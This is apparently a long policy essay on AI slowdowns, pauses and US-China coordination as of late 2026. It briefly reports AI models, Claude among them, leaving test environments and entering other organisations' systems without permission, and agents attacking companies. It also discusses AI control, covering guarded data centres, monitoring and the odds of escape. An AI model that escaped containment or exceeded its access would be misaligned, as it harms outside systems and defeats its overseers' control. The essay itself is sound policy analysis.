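The fallback also needs a lead long enough to be useful. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American downloadable model was about six months behind. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

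These figures don't all measure the same thing. Raschka compares models that people can already use, so a company with a much better unreleased model has a longer lead than the benchmarks show. But a rival that stole the model's weights would catch up almost at once, which is one reason Anthropic's work on security matters to this plan.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic is racing towards the most capable AI it can control, and will then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month at that point. CA23 sees several points in the strategy's favour, including that hardly anyone else has a fully worked-out plan and that commercial success brings influence over policy, but still considers it deeply flawed.

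The value of a short lead depends on how fast safety research progresses during that lead. The table uses the invented rates from the earlier example of Bostrom's "safety windfall". The starting risk is 50 percent, and the company is assumed to spend its whole lead on safety.

| Lead | Remaining risk with the windfall | Remaining risk with ordinary research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 45% | 50% |
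| 3 months | 37% | 49% |
| 6 months | 34% | 47% |
| 12 months | 28% | 45% |

Even three months are well worth having with the windfall, but they leave a risk that few people would accept if they had a better choice. Using up the lead achieves almost nothing if there is no windfall. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei is more hopeful about what an extra year or two could achieve, but by his own figures the American lead is rarely more than a year.

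The fallback also needs an agreement among companies, because those that pause can use only their lead over the nearest company that refuses. If all the leading American companies stopped together, they might have three months to a year before a Chinese company caught up. If one of them refused, the others might have only weeks or a few months. Companies that had raced one another for years would therefore have to agree to stop at the most competitive moment, and a direct pact might break antitrust law. Anyone who thinks a global pause is politically unrealistic has some reason to doubt this agreement too.

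A short lead is also a problem for stopping first. Astral Codex Ten expected it to take one to two years before inspectors had the equipment to check a deal. If the United States paused alone with China three to twelve months behind, China would probably catch up before then. The pause could start negotiations, but the United States would have to rely on cruder checks or resume training while the talks continued. Any lead it had used up would be unavailable for safety work late in AI development, when a month of research might achieve much more.

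Pausing first may still be worthwhile. Suppose, using the windfall figures, that the United States has a six-month lead and uses three months of it to pause. If China doesn't respond, the risk is 37 percent, compared with 34 percent if the United States had kept its full lead. If the pause leads to an agreement, suppose the risk falls to 10 percent. Assuming there would be no agreement otherwise, the pause lowers the overall risk if it has more than about a 12 percent chance of producing one.

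## What has coordination achieved since 2023?

The best result of coordination would be slower capability gains, which would give safety researchers more time. Binding duties are a weaker result, since a law can make developers test their models without slowing them down. Outside checks that a company can end whenever it likes are worth less, and promises that nobody can check or enforce are worth least. By early December 2026, developers and governments had made many promises and set up a few outside checks, but had reached no agreement that limited the speed of AI development.

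Legislatures have created some binding duties without any agreement among rivals. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law doesn't limit how fast they may advance.

### From the open letter to the employees' statement

No frontier developer took the six-month pause that the 2023 letter called for, and no government imposed a moratorium. Talks between the United States and China also began badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a May 2024 meeting in Geneva as a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

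In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They were much closer to the work than the 2023 signatories, and included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. But they asked for less. They wanted the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown, so that the world would have "the option to buy time", and did not say when anyone should use that option.

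Some of them went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. The statement is good evidence that many of the people who would have to carry out a slowdown want one to be possible, but much weaker evidence that they could agree on its terms.

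### The calls of September 2026

Two months later, company leaders began asking for a slowdown. The attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed Amodei when Jacob Coxon, a leading researcher at Anthropic, resigned and told the BBC there was "a strong chance that we could all die" if development didn't slow down. Collins (2026) reports in *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* that Elon Musk called Amodei "right" after Amodei published his pacing plan on 12 September.

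Sam Altman agreed too, and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) also report that he saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He expected AI progress to remain rapid, but thought it "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

Neither government welcomed the idea. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted "to keep it that way". China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt AI governance.

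Amodei supports export controls and has described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world, which makes China's reaction easier to understand. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators already thought Washington had asked for talks on AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected tighter American controls to follow.

### The White House Accord

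On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, so the title doesn't refer only to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

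1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and hears from the auditors directly.

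The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no legal force, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks was more satisfied and announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

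None of the four layers limits the pace of development, so a company could put all of them in place and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed. The audits might slow it down indirectly if an auditor found a serious problem and the board refused to continue until staff had fixed it. But the auditor and the board would have to be willing to confront the company's management, and the accord provides no penalty if they aren't.

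The accord makes more sense as a response to accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. Better monitoring could prevent some incidents like these even if the companies kept competing.

OpenAI's conduct on the day of the signing was mixed. It presented new products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which should spare it some pressure from investors. But OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding, which could buy a lot of computing power.

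### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The most concrete result so far is that outside evaluators now work inside a frontier company. Anthropic started with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it is not a neutral judge of how fast AI should advance.

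METR is a more independent choice. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

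METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can demand redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are better than the ones METR had for its earlier report on four companies, when lawyers and press staff reviewed the answers it received.

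The harshest criticism is Gyges (2026), *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before Anthropic announced these terms. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to decline to audit it.

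The right to publish partly addresses this, because Anthropic would damage its reputation if it expelled evaluators who had just criticised it. But that right doesn't let METR stop anything. The redactions can also matter a great deal, as when Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from its October assessment of AI-led research.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports another reservation, from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who said the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The evaluators can already examine how safely Anthropic works, but Anthropic and its rivals do not yet have an agreement on the pace of development for the evaluators to check.

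### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Two weeks after China rejected the companies' calls, Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical descriptions of both plans. China was therefore willing to discuss AI risk despite having rejected the companies' calls. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes Xi as the more cautious leader, since he said AI must develop under human control while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity.

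Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". It could be very useful if a swarm of American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese hospitals, because Washington could explain that it hadn't ordered the attack. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts valued the working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating.

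The channel may have taken some time to set up. On 11 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent still hoped to build one with China and exchange standards for testing models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that AI should have "minimum guardrails". Trump admitted that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

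Huamani and Chan report that Amodei ranked possible agreements with China from the most feasible to the hardest in his September essay. His ranking is a useful scale for judging what coordination has achieved.

| Possible agreement | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | A promise to keep people involved in major military decisions |
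| Test models for dangerous abilities before release | An American hope of exchanging testing standards |
| Limit the speed of recursive self-improvement | None announced |
| Limit the overall pace of development, or pause it | None announced |

The promise about military decisions belongs near the easiest level, and neither government has announced a way to verify it. So far the two countries have agreed only on things that slow neither of them down, and they are still competing hard on other matters. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent argued afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and Trump said he would not allow strong regulations that "control and suppress" AI.

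Still, the leaders of both countries discussed AI at two meetings in two months and plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. That is much more contact than in 2024. If either leader later wanted a slowdown, officials would already have a place to propose it.

### Has progress slowed?

The companies kept releasing stronger models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's essay. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable completed 41.3 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance work. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each completed about 21 percent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) announced two more models the same month.

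The November releases don't show whether the leaders' calls meant anything. Developing a frontier model takes months, so much of the work on those models probably came before the calls. Pacing also permits new models. Cheng (2026), *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, quotes Amodei's warning that "progress will still seem fast" even if companies slowed down. Any slowdown has to be measured against how fast the companies would have advanced otherwise.

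METR estimated in October that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If, for example, they would have improved two and a half times as fast without any restraint, Anthropic would have cut its pace by a fifth even though progress had sped up. Nobody knows how fast the models would have improved without restraint, so Altman's promise of progress "slower than it otherwise could be" is very hard to test.

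Benchmarks are also too imprecise to show a modest slowdown this soon. If improvement on *TasteVal* slowed by a fifth, frontier models' efficiency would grow 1.74-fold in the next three months instead of doubling, a difference well within the benchmark's margin of error.

No published measure shows slower progress, and the best available evidence points to acceleration. Data from inside the companies would be better evidence, for example the dates when they start training runs and the share of computing power they give to capability research. Embedded evaluators could collect these figures, but Anthropic says information about computing power and training may be too commercially sensitive to publish.

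The few known delays include OpenAI's temporary stop in September to training its most capable models and Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run. Lifland expects the postponement to gain only two or three days. These are the clearest cases of restraint so far, and both companies acted without an agreement between rivals, though the public calls may have made the delays easier for them to justify.

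### Why halts have no comparable record

No frontier developer or state is known to have stopped frontier development long enough to show what a halt would do. OpenAI's stop in September came closest, but the company was releasing new models by November. Governments have intervened more forcefully in the use of finished models. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that the Trump administration had pressed Anthropic to disable access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. This suggests the US government will put heavy pressure on a leading company when it sees a threat to national security, but disabling a finished model doesn't stop its developer from training the next one.

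Nobody has tried a halt for long, so the record since 2023 doesn't show that a halt would fail to make AI safer. It is better evidence about whether anyone will adopt one, though still weak. If there had been a constant 20 percent chance each year that a major developer or state would begin a lasting halt, the chance of seeing none in the 3.7 years since the open letter would be 0.8^3.7, or about 44 percent. With a 50 percent chance each year, it would be about 8 percent. The record is therefore a good reason to doubt that a halt was likely in any given year, but not to treat one as impossible. The yearly chance has probably also changed since 2023, now that AI has caused serious incidents and company leaders talk openly about slowing down.

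Coordination looks more feasible than a halt partly because people count its easiest forms, such as a telephone line or a voluntary audit, while a halt counts only if it stops some development. It is fairer to compare a halt with a verified slowdown like the one in *AI 2040*. Nobody has tried such a slowdown either, so the same calculation applies to it.

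## What harm could a halt or an agreement do?

A halt or an agreement could leave the world worse off even if it slowed AI exactly as planned. Carlsmith supports restraint, but he worries that it could concentrate power, let authoritarian states gain ground, provoke a backlash, or build up an overhang that society has had no time to adapt to. He thinks these harms could outweigh the benefits of a particular policy even while misaligned AI remains a serious danger. Other writers worry about a financial crash or a halt that never ends.

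### Concentration of power

Carlsmith is most concerned about power. Within one country, a regulator could approve AI development and leave each company in charge of its own models. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but doesn't build them, and several manufacturers still compete.

Rival countries have no regulator that they would all trust with their secrets. They could pool their methods, perhaps in a single international project. Or one country or coalition could become strong enough to approve its own development and forbid everyone else's. Either way, whoever decides whether AI may advance would also control the most powerful AI. Carlsmith is especially uneasy about restraint that relies on AI-powered military dominance by one coalition, "even a democratic one".

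A plain halt avoids much of this, because nobody has to approve the next model, but it needs stricter policing. Because the legal frontier isn't moving, inspectors have to catch hidden projects that are smaller and at an earlier stage. They would have to watch researchers as well as chips. So the main danger under a slowdown is that a few people control advanced AI, while under a halt it is that governments gain sweeping powers to monitor and punish. If hidden projects began to catch up after a few years of a halt, governments might also have to decide very quickly who could resume development.

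Enforcement could lead to war under either policy. Carlsmith thinks the risk grows as a coalition relies more on sabotage or attack and less on consent. He also thinks a war between great powers could threaten humanity's future. The risk of war is probably higher under a halt, since a halt can't offer reluctant countries new AI systems in return for joining.

The race also concentrates power, in companies as well as governments, and a delay would give people time to build better checks on both. Carlsmith adds that even countries with no fear of misaligned AI might join an agreement to stop one nation from seizing military supremacy. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring them to work openly, and giving their powers an expiry date. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has tried them on a body able to overrule both the United States and China.

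### Protection for the leading companies

A halt or an agreement could also concentrate power in the companies that are already ahead. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warns that safety rules could leave the most powerful technology to groups rich enough to train models or unscrupulous enough to steal them. It recommends supporting open-source development, which spreads power more widely but makes a later halt harder to enforce.

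EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the slowdown that company leaders called for in September. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller competitors from catching up, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The leading companies would get time to earn back what they spent on existing models. They might also head off stricter laws, such as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that US senator Bernie Sanders proposed.

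A halt could protect the leading companies from competition even more than an agreement could, though critics usually raise this objection against agreements. The 2025 draft treaty would let people keep using existing frontier models but forbid anyone to train a new one of that size. A newcomer could not legally build a competitor, and the leading companies would keep their customers without having to improve anything.

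The charge is even more serious for coordination than for a halt, because an agreement could protect the companies while letting them grow, and they may help write the rules.

### Authoritarian advantage

For restraint to hand lasting dominance to an authoritarian state, all of the following would have to be true:

1. The state keeps developing AI while democratic countries hold back.
2. It overtakes them before they can resume.
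3. It keeps control of the AI it builds.
4. Its lead in AI gives it lasting military or economic power.

A halt by the United States alone could easily let China overtake it, because Chinese developers are probably less than a year behind. It is much less certain that China would then dominate, because the Chinese government would gain nothing if it lost control of its superintelligence.

Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that there is a real trade-off. He suspects that some of them assume nobody could control superintelligence, or that permanent authoritarian rule could not be nearly as bad as extinction. He doesn't think either assumption is safe enough to justify ignoring the trade-off. He is right to be cautious, at least about control, because anyone who expects great benefits from aligned superintelligence has to accept that a dictator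 might be able to align one too.

A verified global halt is different because the authoritarian state has to stop as well. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Suppose that extinction is worth 0, a world led by the country itself is worth 1, and a world led by its rival is worth *a*. If joint restraint leads to a world halfway between the two, the outcomes have these values:

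| Outcome | Value | Value if *a* is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The country races and wins | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The country stops and its rival wins | 0.4 × *a* | 0.2 |
| Both hold back | 0.9 × (1 + *a*)/2 | 0.68 |

Stopping alone is much worse than winning, but joint restraint is better than even a certain win if *a* is above about 0.11. A country with these beliefs should prefer joint restraint unless it thinks life under its rival would be only slightly better than extinction. The percentages are illustrative, and a country that thought joint restraint was less safe would need a higher *a* to prefer it.

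The leading country could lose more of its lead under a verified slowdown than under a global halt. A halt can keep every country at its current level, whereas a slowdown with joint approval of new models may require the leader to reveal its methods. But a country that cheats gains more under a halt, and an authoritarian government may find it easier to hide a project. The case for a global halt as protection against authoritarian dominance therefore depends on how well compliance can be verified.

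### Financial shock

Investors have lent AI companies a great deal of money because they expect AI to keep advancing quickly. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the hyperscalers, the largest cloud-computing companies, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice as much as in 2025, and about 8 percent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. The Bank expects AI businesses to need even more financing in 2027.

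Bonds are only part of what these companies have promised to pay. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including leases, guarantees and purchase commitments (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). The companies also have large incomes and valuable assets, so this figure is not a forecast of losses.

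The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. If a halt stopped new training, the AI company would need fewer chips and less data-centre space. The chipmaker would lose sales and part of its investment at the same time, and data-centre owners might struggle to repay their lenders. The Bank also notes that rising public debt has left governments less able to respond to a shock.

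Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger who owns AI shares, tried to estimate the damage in *Financial costs of an AI pause*. In this scenario, an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90 percent and capabilities advance at a fifth of their normal speed. The model gives these falls in market value:

| Group | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
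|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | 69% | 64% |
| Chipmakers | 56% | 50% |
| Companies selling AI applications | 44% | 34% |
| Hyperscalers | 34% | 24% |
| Other companies in the S&P 500 | 12% | 1% |
| S&P 500 overall | 28% | 18% |

Outside AI, share prices mostly recover within a year, so the lasting damage falls on people who invested in AI, including through pension funds. Lower interest rates would offset some of the harm. Bayesian Investor predicts rates of about 7 percent in 2029 with the pause, compared with 11 percent without any regulation of AI.

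These figures depend on very optimistic expectations about AI. In the model, annual AI revenue without a pause reaches about $200 trillion by 2040, more than the whole world economy produces today. Much of the estimated loss therefore comes from giving up a boom that might not have happened anyway. The model also assumes that share prices before the pause are not a bubble. If they are, they would eventually fall even without a pause. Assuming less dependence on AI and on new training reduces the immediate fall in the S&P 500 to 19 percent, while assuming more raises it to 36 percent.

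A commenter on the post objects that it confuses the stock market with the economy, because money that leaves AI companies goes to other industries. This is a fair reason to expect less harm to long-term growth, but lenders would still lose money if their borrowers couldn't repay them. The published results cover share prices, revenue and interest rates but not defaults, and widespread defaults could do more damage than the falls in the table.

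Gradual limits would probably not prevent a fall in share prices. In the model, extending the pause from one year to four deepens the immediate fall in the S&P 500 by only about 2 percentage points. The rules that follow the pause matter more. The index falls by 24.5 percent if they allow 75 percent of unregulated progress, and by 30.3 percent if they allow 30 percent. Investors care about how fast AI will advance over the next decade or more, so a credible agreement to slow AI development until 2040 could cause share prices to fall sharply on the day governments announced it.

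Limits that tightened gradually would protect lenders better than a sudden halt. Companies could keep earning money from better models, finish the data centres they had already paid for, and borrow less for new ones. *AI 2040* would allow large increases in computing power, so chipmakers would lose fewer sales than under a halt. The danger of defaults is therefore a stronger argument against a sudden halt than against a slowdown. It is also a reason to halt early if governments are going to halt AI at all, since the debts are still growing.

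### A halt that never ends

A financial collapse could also make a pause permanent, which is why wolajacy fears an "AI winter". On this view, AI progress looks exponential only because spending has grown so fast, and it would slow sharply if investors left. wolajacy writes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", and so thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

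Grace thinks development would very probably restart, and Bayesian Investor's model also suggests a long collapse is unlikely. In the model, AI revenue falls by 2 percent in the first year of the pause and then grows by 33 percent in the second, partly because cheaper computing encourages people to use existing models more. These figures are assumptions, but they show that stopping new training need not stop the income that would pay for a restart.

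Law and politics could make a halt permanent even if investors wanted to return. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* compares AI to human cloning and to germline editing, which changes DNA that children inherit. It is unclear whether governments will ever lift their bans on either. But far fewer people stand to profit from cloning than from AI, and an earlier halt in genetics was temporary. In 1974 scientists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed them under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar in 1975.

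How long a halt lasts could depend heavily on the rule for ending it. Suppose the United States and China vote every five years, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of voting to resume development. If the halt continues until both vote to end it, it has a 32 percent chance of surviving four votes. If it expires unless both vote to renew it, that chance is only 0.4 percent. The second rule therefore protects well against a permanent halt, but it could also restart the race before alignment researchers are ready.

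Carlsmith thinks a decision never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he doubts that humanity could carry it out, because some actors would not hold back. He is more worried about advocates who demand something like a formal proof of safety before lifting a halt. During the wait, people would still face the risk of pandemics and nuclear war, and existing AI might make biological attacks easier. An unreachable standard could do the same harm under a slowdown by blocking every new model. The danger is greater under a halt because development stays stopped until governments agree to resume it.

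### Backlash and bad design

A halt could also end too soon and, as Bostrom fears, discredit later attempts. *AI pause the case for ASAP* considers the broader worry that a seemingly unnecessary pause could turn people against AI safety in general, especially if it had hurt the economy. But it argues that nobody can stop development at exactly the right moment, because stopping takes time, and that one successful pause would make another much more likely.

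A successful pause might not look successful, because people would immediately notice the fall in their pensions but could not see the disaster that the pause had prevented. Bayesian Investor expects the economic damage to create "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken the pause, while voters who fear for their jobs press to keep it. The accidents of 2026 should make a pause easier to defend now than in 2023, because supporters can point to AI agents that have already attacked other companies.

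Badly drafted rules would make a backlash more likely. Bayesian Investor assumes that regulators could not cleanly separate dangerous research from harmless research, and would slow other high-performance computing by 15 percent. That could delay work in fields such as weather forecasting and drug design, and turn scientists outside frontier AI against the policy. The risk is greater with a halt than with an agreement because a halt forbids more.

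Weak agreements can also waste political support by persuading people that somebody has dealt with the problem. A slowdown that delays stricter laws helps only if companies follow it. EconoTimes gives the example of the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid while under pressure to catch up with Airbus. AI companies under similar pressure could appear to comply while concealing what their models can do. After an accident, the public might stop trusting both the companies and the evaluators.

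The table compares the harms under four options. The ratings are rough judgements, based on the assumption that countries verify a global halt or a slowdown reasonably well.

| Harm | National halt | Global halt | Pacing by companies | Verified slowdown | What the rating rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few people control advanced AI | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Argument |
| Intrusive surveillance | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Argument, with some evidence from arms control |
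| War over enforcement | Low | High | Low | Medium | Argument |
| Protection for leading companies | Low, if foreign rivals continue | High, in a smaller market | High | Medium | Argument |
| Authoritarian dominance | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Evidence on the size of leads, argument about the rest |
| Financial shock | High | High | Low | Medium | Evidence on borrowing, one investor's model of the losses |
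| Permanent loss of superintelligence | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Argument, with a few precedents from genetics |
| Backlash | High | High | Low | Medium | Argument |
| False reassurance | Low | Low | High | Medium | Argument, with precedents from other industries |

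## Is a global shutdown better than a verified slowdown?

A global halt and a verified slowdown could each do serious harm, and either might collapse. *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, compares the two directly and recommends the slowdown, but the choice is closer than the recommendation suggests. In an online discussion, one of the scenario's writers at the project calls the shutdown a serious proposal that "might even be better".

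### The five plans

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and in 2029 the new president has five plans to choose from. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* briefly describes each.

Plan A is the verified slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, explains its four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The United States and China would ban the sudden jumps in capability that AI-led research could produce. AI companies would publish nearly all their research. Other companies and countries could catch up with the leaders, so that no single company or government controlled the best AI. And if the deal broke down, each government could destroy the data centres its rival had built since signing. The plan runs roughly like this:

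| Period | What happens under Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The two governments make the deal, and training stops for about a year |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at AI about as good as the best human experts |
| Late 2030s | Huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment in guarded data centres |
| About 2040 | Governments give aligned AIs the final say over things like nuclear launches, and superintelligence follows |

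The data centres would need guarding because nobody would be sure that the expert-level AIs were aligned. According to Astral Codex Ten, the data centres' internet connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. This approach, which researchers call *control*, is meant to get useful work out of an AI safely even if the AI has goals its developers never intended.

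This slowdown would still feel extremely fast to anyone living through it. In the plan's economic forecasts, every citizen receives a yearly payment that starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. By 2037, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. Mowshowitz, who takes the plan seriously, thinks these forecasts are too optimistic but that the plan would still make sense with a much smaller boom. A shutdown would also give up less if the boom were smaller.

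Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Even if they do, Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

Plan S, for "shut it all down", would stop frontier AI development worldwide. The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed version. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, is most sympathetic to a version that halts capability gains for at least three to five years. Developers would then build expert-level AI and eventually superintelligence, but much more slowly than under Plan A.

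Lifland's version of the shutdown is fairly similar to Plan A. Both begin with a stop and end in superintelligence, and they differ mainly in how long the stop lasts and how fast development goes afterwards.

Under Plan B, the United States sabotages rival projects to gain time. Under Plan C, it uses the time its lead provides for safety work just before superintelligence. This is much like the fallback that opponents of stopping first want to protect. Under Plan D, everyone keeps racing.

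### Why Lifland prefers the slowdown

Lifland thinks Plan S would be a big improvement on Plans B, C and D but worse than Plan A, mainly because agreements break down. Lifland puts the chance that a deal dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years at roughly 35 to 40 percent, with a lot of uncertainty. Such agreements also often broke down in war games run by members of the project.

The project's usual estimate for ten years is about 50 percent. If both figures are right, a deal that survives its first five years has only about a 20 percent chance of failing in the next five. Most of the danger comes early, so what people achieve in the first few years matters a great deal.

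If the deal collapsed after three years, people would have had better AI systems to help with alignment research and advise governments under Plan A than under Plan S, which would have gained them time but much less useful work from AI. This is a good argument for Plan A, but the gap after three years may be small, because Plan A stops training for about the first year and researchers would have had only about two years with improving models. The gap would be much larger after five years, when Plan A is due to reach expert-level AI.

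Lifland also guesses that a shutdown is more likely to collapse than a slowdown, because better AI could help people develop technologies that keep a deal stable. Lifland isn't confident about this, since new AI could also destabilise a deal by changing the balance of power.

Lifland thinks the main advantage of Plan S is that its first phase is simpler and therefore harder to get wrong. Under Plan A, regulators might misjudge a model and let developers move too fast. If agreements hardly ever broke down, Lifland would consider the two plans close in value and might prefer the shutdown. Even then, Lifland would want to build superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because of the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and covert projects. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how long Lifland expects agreements to last.

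### The case for a shutdown

The only basic rule Plan S needs at first is that nobody trains a more capable AI until there is very strong agreement that it's a good idea. Plan A requires regulators to keep deciding what is safe while companies keep building. Supporters of a shutdown point out that nobody has worked out rules that reliably separate a good safety case from a bad one. They think Plan A needs much better government than the world seems likely to have, and they want to break the companies' momentum before anyone relies on regulators' judgements about safety.

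They are also more pessimistic about alignment. Soares, quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, thinks people who work with AIs on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers and continue even if the honest conclusion is that they should stop.

Control would also have to work for years at dozens of companies. Suppose that 30 companies run expert-level AI for five years, and that each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of a serious escape. These numbers are invented, but they would make the chance of at least one escape about 14 percent. Lowering each company's yearly chance to 0.01 percent would reduce the total to about 1.5 percent. An escape might not end in catastrophe, but the example shows how reliable the safeguards would have to be, even at the least careful company.

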